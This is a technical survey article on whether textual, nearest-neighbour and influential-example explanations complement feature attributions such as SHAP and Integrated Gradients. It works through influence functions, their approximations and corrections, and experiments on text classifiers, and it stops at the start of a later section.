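# Whether textual, nearest-neighbour and influential-example explanations can complement feature attributions

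## What does a feature attribution show, and what does it leave out?

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. It might map a loan application to a probability of default, a photograph to the label "cat", or a sentence from a review to the label "positive". A person can understand a small linear model by reading its coefficients, but a neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can understand it by reading them. Explanation methods take a trained model and one of its predictions, and produce something short that should give a person some idea of why the model made that prediction.

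A feature attribution, the best-known kind of explanation, gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. The parts, or features, may be columns in a table, pixels in an image or words in a sentence. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes a fake-news detector whose attribution highlights words and gives each a weight. The higher the weight, the more the word pushes the sentence towards "fake". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines a feature attribution method very permissively, as any mapping that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d real numbers. This definition doesn't require the numbers to be accurate, so their accuracy depends on how a method computes them.

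Researchers offer three kinds of explanation besides feature attributions: a written reason for the prediction, the training examples most similar to the input, and the training examples that most influenced the prediction. Whether any of these adds information depends on how much the attribution scores already show.

### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute the scores

Two methods recur throughout the literature, both from 2017: SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, and Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues.

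SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. The method needs to know what the output would be if the model had only some of the features, say a set S. Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other data and averages the results:

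$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The features in S keep their actual values, and the rest are random draws. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, distinguish two ways of drawing them. The marginal version ignores the features already in S, and so may feed the model combinations that never occur, such as a newborn with a mortgage. The conditional version draws only values that go with those in S, but it can then give credit to a column that the model never uses, merely because that column correlates with one that it does use. With either choice, the score of feature j is

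$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The formula defines feature j's score as the average change in the output when j is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. The number of sets S doubles with every extra feature, so in practice software estimates the sum. Palikhe and colleagues list this heavy computation among SHAP's drawbacks for language models, along with the lack of an obvious way to "remove" a word.

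Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients (a gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes) and a reference input, or baseline, x′. For images the baseline is often a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradient on the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

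Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete, which means that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline (for SHAP, its average output over the data used to fill in missing features). Both are also linear, so a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP give zero to a feature that the model ignores.

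This works well for simple models. When the model is linear, SHAP recovers its coefficients, as Günther and colleagues point out. For more complicated models, two methods often give very different scores for the same prediction. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han et al., 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and a common form of SHAP, all fit a simple approximation to the model near the input. They differ in what counts as near and in how they measure the error of the fit, so it is not surprising that their scores differ too.

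### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose one model multiplies two features and another averages them. For both models, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Model | Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Output at (1, 1) | Output if x₁ falls to 0.5 | Output if x₁ falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the product, the first feature to enter changes nothing because the other is still 0, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature enters second in half of the orders, so SHAP gives each a score of 1/2. In the average, each feature adds 1/2 whenever it enters, so its SHAP score is also 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. The gradient of the product with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and has a mean of 1/2, while the gradient of the average is 1/2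 throughout.

If x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ her collateral, the product describes a lender who requires both, and the average describes one who lets one make up for the other. An applicant about to lose her job would want to know which kind of lender she has, but the scores are correct and identical in both cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem requires, first, that the attribution method be complete and linear. Second, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, meaning that it contains models which behave one way close to the input and differently further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Third, the question must be a counterfactual about the neighbourhood of the input, such as whether the output would fall if x₁ fell somewhat, and the baseline must lie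 outside that neighbourhood. Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. For example, if a rule gives the answer "the output would fall" with probability at least 0.8 for every model where that is true, then it also gives that answer with probability at least 0.8 for some model where it is false, so its guarantee is no better than that of a coin weighted to give the same answer 80% of the time.

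The product model illustrates why. If we add a term that depends only on x₁ and equals 1/2 − 2x₁ when x₁ is below 1/4 and zero otherwise, the model stays the same near the input (1, 1). But its output at the baseline rises from 0 to 1/2, so completeness requires the scores to sum to 1/2 instead of 1. By linearity, the new term's scores are added to the old ones, and since the term uses only x₁, the score of x₁ takes the whole reduction and drops from 1/2 to 0. A user would then see a score of zero for x₁, even though halving x₁ still halves the output. A larger term would make the score negative, and a suitable term can give it any value without changing the model near the input.

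The paper went through peer review and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. It is easy to overstate. The theorem establishes that such models exist within a rich class; it gives no estimate of how often a network trained on real data resembles one. It leaves simple classes such as linear models alone, and also methods that are not complete and linear, though such methods may have troubles of their own. Nor does it cover every change to the input. In the table, moving x₁ to 0.5 is the kind of change that the theorem is about, whereas moving it to 0 reaches the baseline value and falls outside the neighbourhood. (The two lenders differ there too, but that follows from the arithmetic of the example and needs no theorem.)

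As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which requires none of the three other kinds of explanation. One extra run with x₁ at 0.5 distinguishes the two lenders. So when a user can query the model freely and wants to know what would happen if a feature were different, a text or a set of training examples has to be judged against a direct test that takes little compute.

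In a preprint, Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The prediction already rules out every model that would have given a different output for this input, and the explanation rules out some more. They count the explanation as informative only if the remaining models form a less complex set, not just a smaller one, where a set's complexity is roughly how well its members can fit random labels. SHAP is then uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Plain gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative when the function's slope and curvature are limited. They conjecture informally that useful explanations of this kind exist for every input only when the model is already simple. But information other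 than an explanation can also make the scores informative. For example, a developer could disclose that the model is shallow or smooth, or vouch that an explanation holds across a whole region around the input.

### Rankings when features overlap

Many users ignore the numbers and read only the ranking of features. That ranking can be unreliable when features carry the same information, as annual income and monthly salary do. How SHAP divides the credit between them depends on which one the model happened to pick up in training. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) studies this problem in gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. If an early tree splits on income, it captures most of the signal that income and salary share, which leaves salary little to contribute. Training with another random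 seed may reverse their ranks. According to the paper, using a single larger model does not fix the instability, and an extremely large one makes it worse.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), published with code and proofs under the account name DrakeCaraker, gives a four-line proof that no ranking of features can agree with the scores of each individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. Suppose that training sometimes produces a model in which income outscores salary and sometimes one in which salary outscores income. A ranking that orders every pair must place one above the other. If it stays the same after retraining, it contradicts the models that score the two features in the opposite order.

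A proof assistant, software that checks each logical step, has verified the argument, which is only four lines long and easy to check by hand. In the paper's experiments, 50 retrainings on a standard breast-cancer dataset gave 24 different lists of the top three features, and 68 per cent of 77 public datasets showed some instability. These figures deserve more caution than the proof, because the repository lists the paper as submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but not as accepted.

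How much this matters depends on what the user wants. A rejected applicant wants to know about the model that rejected her, so her explanation isn't flawed just because a retrained model would have a different one. But the difference is a serious problem for a researcher who infers from the ranking that income matters more than salary *in the world*. DrakeCaraker proposes averaging the scores over many retrained models, so that interchangeable features tie. That suits the researcher, but it gives the applicant an explanation of an average model instead of the one that rejected her.

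### What the scores do not contain

Besides being easy to read too much into, the scores leave some things out. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because these patients received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

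Suppose a feature attribution for a patient with asthma gives asthma a negative score, correctly showing that it lowered the model's estimate. A doctor may well find this odd and pause over it, which is valuable. But the score doesn't show her that the pattern came from training records of patients who had asthma, received intensive care and lived. The attribution scores only the features of the current input and contains no training records.

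A feature attribution also leaves out relations between features. One number per feature cannot show that a prediction depended on asthma together with intensive treatment, or that the strict lender required both income and collateral. The problem is worse for text, because much of what matters in a sentence is how its words relate. If a model classifies two sentences as equivalent because they share vocabulary, the attribution may highlight every word but leave the reader to guess that the overlap was the reason.

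A feature attribution also contains no reason in words. It might give asthma a value of −0.12, but it doesn't include a claim that a doctor could check or reject, such as "Asthmatic patients in these records survived more often because they got more care."

### Reasons, similar examples and influential examples

The idea of filling such gaps with other kinds of explanation is about as old as the modern debate. Lipton listed the common approaches to explaining a trained model as natural-language explanations, visualisations, and explanations by example. He also discussed saliency maps, which highlight the pixels whose change would most affect the output, and warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Later researchers proposed using text and examples alongside attributions, and explanations by example have since split into two kinds.

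A written explanation may be an extractive rationale, which is a span of the input selected as evidence for a prediction, or a free-text rationale, which gives a reason in ordinary sentences and usually comes from the model itself. Only free text can add information that is not in the input, such as a general rule or a fact about hospitals. Unlike a highlighted phrase, it can also state a false reason for the prediction. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another learned to produce commentary like that of human players. The commentary might sound right and still misdescribe why the first model chose a move, because training had rewarded similarity to human commentary.

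A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the user the training examples closest to the input. Lipton traces the method to Caruana and colleagues in 1999. A neural network turns each input into a vector of internal activations, its representation, before it produces an output. The method computes this vector for the new input and every training example, then returns the few examples with the closest vectors. In effect, the user learns that the model classified this tumour as malignant because it resembles these others. Part of the appeal is that doctors argue from earlier cases in much the same way. If the pneumonia model were given an asthmatic patient, the neighbours would probably include other asthmatics who survived, and a doctor might see why if the records mentioned their treatment. Without that information, she would see only that similar patients had survived, and might trust the model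 more.

Influential examples are the training examples that most changed the prediction, and they need not resemble the input. An example's influence is its leave-one-out effect, which is how far the prediction moves when the model is retrained without that example. Retraining for every example in a large dataset is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect, for instance with influence functions, which use gradients instead of retraining. Any such estimate is called an influence score. An example can also closely resemble the input and have little influence. If a thousand nearly identical training records are all close neighbours of the input, removing any one of them hardly changes the prediction.

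### Faithful, plausible, useful

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it matches what actually produced the output, from its plausibility, or how well it convinces a human reader. Palikhe and colleagues describe a well-known tension between the two, which they expect to be sharper in language models than in smaller systems. Lipton had already warned against tuning explanations to please their audience, since this can produce misleading ones by accident as easily as by design. He compared misleading explanations to admissions decisions that cite "leadership" or "originality" and disguise discrimination.

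*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites evidence that the faithfulness of feature attributions varies with the task and the model, so a good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in another. Günther and colleagues also observe that an explanation may be perfectly faithful to the model and still be trivial.

Simulatability measures an explanation's usefulness by how much it helps an observer predict the model's outputs on other inputs. (Lipton uses the same word for whether a person could work through the entire model by hand.) Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this kind of usefulness with people, on text and on tables, and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it had helped them. That result is a good reason to distrust any study that only asks users which explanation they liked.

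### Three tests of "complement"

To call another form a complement to feature attributions could mean several things, and much of the disagreement goes away once they are apart. Three tests separate them:

1. The other form answers a question that the attribution does not.
2. Its answer is faithful.
3. A user who has both does better at some task than a user who has the attribution alone.

Textual, nearest-neighbour and influential-example explanations all pass the first test almost by definition, because a list of feature scores contains no sentences, similar cases or training records. An invented reason would also pass, so faithfulness needs a separate test, with a different standard for each form. A natural standard for an influence score is the leave-one-out effect. Written reasons have no equally clean standard, so researchers have to alter the input or the reasoning and check whether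 the output changes accordingly.

A faithful explanation may also be too long or too technical to help anyone, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Lipton points out that similar cases may help a doctor with a diagnosis even if they shed no light on the model's inner workings. The doctor would be using them as evidence about the patient, and a hospital could get that benefit from a search tool without explaining the model.

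The third test is the hardest to run, largely because of its control group. Researchers have to show everyone the attribution and only some people the other form of explanation as well. If the control group saw only the prediction, the attribution alone might account for the whole gain. Researchers then have to score both groups on a task with a right answer, such as predicting the model's next output or noticing that its advice is wrong.

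## How are influential training examples found, and what do they show?

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of 50,000 training examples would require training the model 50,000 times. The best-known way to avoid this retraining is the influence function, which comes from 1970s statistics, where researchers used it to see how far a single odd observation could shift an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning.

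### From a deleted example to a change in the loss

Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with those parameters does on example z. Call the average loss over the n training examples R(θ), and the parameters that minimise it θ̂. Deleting an example is an abrupt change, and calculus deals in small ones. So Koh and Liang start by giving z a little extra weight ε:

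$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's own share of the average, which amounts to deleting z. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

The gradient ∇ is taken here with respect to the model's parameters, whereas Integrated Gradients uses gradients with respect to the input features. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives the shift in the parameters:

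$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

H is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of R with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes how sharply the average loss curves upwards around the minimum. The sharper the curve in a given direction, the more a small parameter change in that direction raises the loss on the training data. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) describes how the loss on the single example z changes with the parameters. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian estimates how far z shifts the parameters, roughly by dividing the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction.

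Two steps remain. Setting ε to −1/n turns the rate of change into an estimate for deletion, and the chain rule carries the parameter shift over to the loss on a test input:

$$L(z_{test},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{test},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{test},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The sign of the score often causes confusion because papers use opposite conventions. Koh and Liang define the score as the effect of adding weight to z, so a positive score means that z raises the test loss and is harmful. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), like most later work, uses the effect of removing z, as in the formula above, so a positive score means that the test loss would rise without z and that z was helpful.

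Whether a training example counts as "helpful" also depends on the label used in the test loss. With the true label, a helpful example makes the model more accurate. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, instead use the label the model predicted, so a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Someone who wants an explanation is usually looking for these supporting examples.

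### A four-point example

Suppose we use least squares to fit the one-parameter model y = θx to the training points (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). This gives θ = Σxy/Σx² = 9/7, or about 1.286. The first three points lie on the line y = x, and the fourth raises the slope above 1.

A point's residual is e = y − θx and its loss is e²/2, so the gradient of its loss with respect to θ is −xe. The Hessian is the average of x², 7/4. The estimated change in θ on removing a point is therefore (1/4) · (4/7) · (−xe) = −xe/7. With so little data, the exact change is also easy to compute by refitting the line to the other three points.

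| Point removed | Residual | Estimated change in θ | Exact change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 12/7 | −0.245 | −0.286 |
| (2, 2) | −4/7 | +0.163 | +0.381 |
| (1, 1), one copy | −2/7 | +0.041 | +0.048 |

The estimates all have the correct sign. For a new example (1, 1), the model predicts 1.286, which is too high. Removing (1, 3) would lower θ and cut the loss by an estimated 0.070, so (1, 3) is harmful to this prediction. Removing (2, 2) would raise the loss by an estimated 0.047, so (2, 2) is helpful.

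But the estimate ranks (1, 3) as the example with the most influence on θ, when removing (2, 2) actually changes θ the most. The prediction for x = 1 is θ, so a user who asked which training example most changed this prediction would get the wrong one.

The influence function underestimates the change in θ because its Hessian still includes the removed point. The Hessian here is Σx², which is 7 for the full data set, and the point (2, 2) contributes 4 of that. Removing the point leaves 3, so the exact change is the size of the point's gradient, 8/7, divided by 3, or 0.381. The influence function divides 8/7 by 7 instead.

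A point's leverage is its share of the resistance, which is 4/7 for (2, 2) and 1/7 for each of the others. In linear regression, the exact change equals the estimate divided by (1 − leverage), as *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) derives. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of 7/3 for (2, 2), but only 7/6 for the others. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), a paper on whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data, attributes the same factor to whether the Hessian includes the removed example.

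*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) disputes, on the same grounds, many researchers' assumption that influence functions are accurate at least for linear models. It gives a similar example in which the top-scoring point is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most. To correct this, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes using the Hessian without the removed example. For many models, an algebraic shortcut greatly reduces the computation needed, because one example changes the Hessian in only a few directions.

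The correction matters more when the model has many parameters relative to the number of training examples. In linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With ten parameters and a million examples, the average leverage is therefore 1/100,000, and the correction is negligible except for extreme outliers. The correction can be large when there are nearly as many parameters as examples.

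The derivation also assumes that training reached the minimum of a single bowl-shaped loss surface, but a neural network's loss surface is irregular and engineers often stop training early. The loss may then curve downwards in some directions, where inverting the Hessian gives meaningless results. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such repairs also move the scores away from the leave-one-out effect, and how reliable the scores are in practice needs separate testing.

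### Cutting the cost

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a network with 100 million parameters, which is small by present standards, that makes 10¹⁶ entries, or about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid building the full matrix by using an algorithm from the 1990s that multiplies the Hessian by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. A series of these products is enough to approximate the inverse Hessian times the test gradient. They do this once per test input, then score each training example by taking the dot product of the result and the example's own gradient.

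Scoring training examples this way is still slow. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for a single test input, even after freezing two-thirds of the network's layers. A language model's training data contains many millions of passages. Three families of methods reduce the computation further, each with a trade-off.

**Gradient similarity and TracIn** leave out the Hessian. Gradient similarity scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the test gradient, or by the cosine of the angle between them. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, reaches nearly the same formula by another route. A network learns in small steps, and a step on example z moves the parameters against z's gradient by a distance that depends on the learning rate η. The step therefore lowers the test loss by roughly η times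 the dot product of the two gradients, and TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used z:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{test}) = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{test},\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

In practice the software computes gradients at a few saved checkpoints instead of at every step. The sum measures z's contribution during the actual training run, which isn't the same as its leave-one-out effect. For example, near-identical records all have large gradients early in training, so each is credited with a contribution even though it has almost no leave-one-out effect.

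Leaving out the curvature can also distort the scores. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the scores with and without the Hessian. Without it, every training image with the test image's label was scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, only because pixel values are never negative. With the Hessian, many images with the same label as the test image were scored as harmful because they were very different from it by the model's measure.

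TRAK, by Park and colleagues (2023), keeps some curvature information but compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. TRAK also treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, which turns the problem into a logistic regression on the compressed gradients, with a curvature matrix small enough to invert. It then averages the scores over several trained models.

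TRAK gives up the network's non-linearity, some precision in the gradients, and a focus on one particular model. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) describe it as a faster version of datamodels, a method that trains a very large number of models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula to predict the output from which examples were in the subset. They object that datamodels explain a class of models and can miss what one model in the class learned. Averaged attributions had the same drawback for the rejected applicant.

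A later method, TrackStar, uses compressed gradients from a single language model. It replaces the Hessian with the average product of each gradient with itself. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that this average corresponds only loosely to the true curvature.

**Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC)** stays closest to the original formula. It first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change, and which never has negative curvature. It then ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block of the matrix for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's input and the error signal passed back from its output. K-FAC assumes these vectors are statistically independent, so the layer's block splits into two much smaller matrices. For a layer with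 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have two million in total.

K-FAC's independence assumption makes its estimate of the curvature in each direction somewhat inaccurate. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but re-measures the curvature along them, which takes another pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models. The extra pass may add little, though. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared the two methods on a GPT-2-type model, keeping the rest of the calculation the same, the K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97.

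Influence can also be calculated in reverse, by training the model briefly on its own output and seeing which training examples' losses change. This works because the Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the training example and the test input in the influence formula leaves the score unchanged. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, take ten steps towards the output and ten away from it, then rank the training passages by the absolute difference in their loss between the two resulting models. This avoids computing a gradient for every training passage. Because the difference is absolute, however, the ranking does not distinguish passages that supported the output from passages that opposed it.

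### Why the same outliers keep coming back

An example's gradient grows with the model's error on it. In the four-point fit, (1, 3) and (1, 1) have the same x, but the residual of (1, 3) is six times as large, so its score is also six times as large for every test input. In a large dataset, this makes mislabelled and unusual examples rank highest for many unrelated predictions.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often the same training images recur as explanations. For a logistic regression model trained on handwritten digits, they found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different training images turned up, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.168, so it got most of them badly wrong. A small convolutional network trained on photographs of objects (the CIFAR-10 dataset) gave similar results,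 with 2,279 different images.

Their correction, RelatIF, divides each score by the size of the example's effect on the model as a whole. If I(test, i) is the influence of example i on the test loss and gᵢ is the example's gradient, the two versions are

$$\frac{I(test,i)}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{I(test,i)}{\sqrt{I(i,i)}}$$

The first divides an example's influence by how far the example moves the parameters, and the second by the square root of its influence on its own loss. Both find the example to reweight to change this prediction the most when the model may change only by a fixed small amount. They rank examples by the direction in which they move the parameters, not by how far, so an outlier no longer ranks highly just because it moves all the parameters a lot. (In the four-point fit all the points would tie, because a single parameter can move only up or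 down.) With the first version, the number of different top images for the digits rose from 2,704 to 8,582, and their average probability rose from 0.168 to 0.929.

The paper's clearest illustration is a network that classifies surnames by language and correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most helpful training names by raw influence included Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai and Jugai, all Russian names that the network misclassifies as Japanese. RelatIF returned only names ending in "kov", including Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov.

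Most people would find the second list the better explanation, and Barshan and colleagues argue for it partly because misclassified examples do not inspire confidence in a model. That argument rests on plausibility and would be weak by itself, but they also have some evidence from retraining. When they deleted the top image for each of 100 test digits and retrained, the test loss rose by an average of 0.0106 for images chosen by raw influence and 0.0084 for those chosen by RelatIF, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. But deleting the images chosen by raw influence moved the parameters about ten times as far. RelatIF therefore found examples that affected the prediction nearly as much while having far less effect on everything else.

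Even after RelatIF's correction, which favours examples that resemble the input, influence and similarity are different things, at least when similarity is measured by Euclidean distance. A simple similarity search takes less computation but would not find the same examples. Barshan and colleagues compared RelatIF's lists with each test image's nearest neighbours. Depending on the length of the list, 26 to 35 per cent of the examples were the same for the digits, but only 2.6 to 5.6 per cent for the photographs. Raw influence overlapped with the nearest neighbours even less, at no more than 2.7 per cent in either case. When they deleted the nearest neighbour of each test digit and retrained, the loss rose by only 0.0048.

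Nematov and colleagues object to RelatIF because a high-loss example can be informative. If the input is ambiguous, a similar ambiguous example from the training data may show which rule the annotators followed, and RelatIF tends to rank it lower. Their method keeps outliers that are close to the input, and it sorts examples by whether they support the prediction and whether they share its label. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone cleaning a dataset may want to see both lists. Recent work on language models has largely adopted the correction in another form. TrackStar scales all gradients to the same length, as do Sindlinger and colleagues, who do so because outliers would otherwise dominate. For a given test input, this produces the same ranking as the second version of RelatIF if both use the same curvature.

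### What influential examples add to an attribution

Influence methods tend to select high-loss examples, which makes their explanations worse but helps to find bad data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of the 4,147 training emails in a spam dataset. They then ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, and simulated a person who worked down the list and corrected the wrong labels. This repaired the dataset faster than checking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss. A feature attribution for a misclassified email might highlight the word "meeting", but it couldn't show that the model had learned from mislabelled meeting invitations.

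Another of Koh and Liang's experiments shows how influence can be used to trace a learned pattern to its source. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

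The model's coefficient for being a child did not reveal the fault, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. Computing every training patient's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child showed that the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. The three who had been readmitted pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

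The comparison is a little unfair to feature attributions, because a table of coefficients describes the whole model. An attribution for that particular child might well have given age a high score. But it would not have shown that the model's entire experience of children came from four patients, which is the fact that a hospital would need in order to fix the problem. (The same mathematics can also score the features *within* an influential training example, so the two kinds of explanation can work together.)

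Influence can also reveal differences between models that give the same answer. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, and both correctly labelled a photograph of a clownfish. In the first, a support vector machine working on raw pixels, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from the photograph's, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. In the second, a large pretrained image network, the most helpful images showed the distinctive markings of clownfish, and some of the most helpful were pictures of dogs. A feature attribution could have shown which pixels each model used, but not that training images of dogs helped one of them predict "fish".

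### An early comparison on text

In 2020 Han and colleagues compared influential training examples with feature attributions on language tasks, which they believed no one had done before. They trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In natural-language inference, it decided whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. They computed the attributions by multiplying each word's gradient by its embedding, the vector that represents the word in the network. They did not test SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

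An initial check of whether the influence scores were meaningful involved removing a tenth of the training data and retraining the model. Removing the examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 6.0 per cent on sentiment and 11.6 per cent on inference. Removing a random tenth lowered confidence by 1.7 per cent on sentiment and barely changed it on inference. Because the check removed examples in blocks of 1,000, it offers little assurance about the few ranked highest.

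For the comparison, Han and colleagues first checked whether the word with the highest attribution score also tends to occur in influential training examples with the predicted label. It did for sentiment, but the trend was reversed for inference. They then deleted one word from the test input, recomputed the influence scores, and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples (the top 0.1 per cent) remained in the top ten.

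| Word deleted from the input | Sentiment: top examples kept | Inference: top examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected that deleting the word with the highest attribution score would change the list of influential examples the most, because the prediction relies on that word. This was true for sentiment analysis, but for natural language inference, deleting the word with the most negative score changed the list more. They concluded that the two methods largely agree on sentiment and disagree on inference.

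The two methods disagree only in part. In both tasks, words with strong positive or negative scores changed the list more than words with middling scores did, so the attributions did at least identify words that mattered to the influence scores. The samples were also small, with 50 sentences for sentiment and 30 for inference, and the disagreement does not by itself show which method is wrong.

The more lasting part of the paper is about what the influential examples had in common. The inference sentences came from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. It is used to detect models that have learned to mistake shared words for entailment because of a spurious correlation in the training data. In one test pair, the model correctly answered that the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary"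 entails the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager".

The attribution coloured individual words, which gave little idea of why the model chose its answer. The influential training examples were unrelated to managers or secretaries but, like the test pair, each contained two texts with many of the same words. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Some also had the same reversal of order as the test pair. A reader could reasonably suspect that the model had got the right answer by matching words, without understanding the passive voice.

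To test the suspicion, Han and colleagues plotted every training example's influence against its word overlap and fitted a curve. If the model relies on overlap, examples with strong positive or negative influence should have more overlap than those with little influence, and the curve should bend upwards. The bend was about five times as strong for the HANS sentences (0.0033) as for 50 ordinary inference pairs (0.00065). It was just as strong when the model answered "not entailed", which suggests that overlap still affected those answers. When they inserted a "not" into the hypotheses, the bend for overlap shrank from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the bend for negation changed from negative to slightly positive.

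This tells the user more than highlighted words do, but she still has to think of word overlap before she can measure it. Han and colleagues also warn that finding a pattern among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. The examples may share something else that nobody thought to plot.

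## Do influence scores pick out the data that shaped the prediction?

Han and colleagues' suspicion about word overlap came from a list of influential examples, so it is only as reliable as the influence scores used to choose them. An influence score should estimate an example's leave-one-out effect, but the formula rests on assumptions that deep networks violate. Even a perfect estimate might not help much, because the leave-one-out effect can change when the model is retrained with another random seed, and an example may matter only together with others. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

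### What the formula estimates in a deep network

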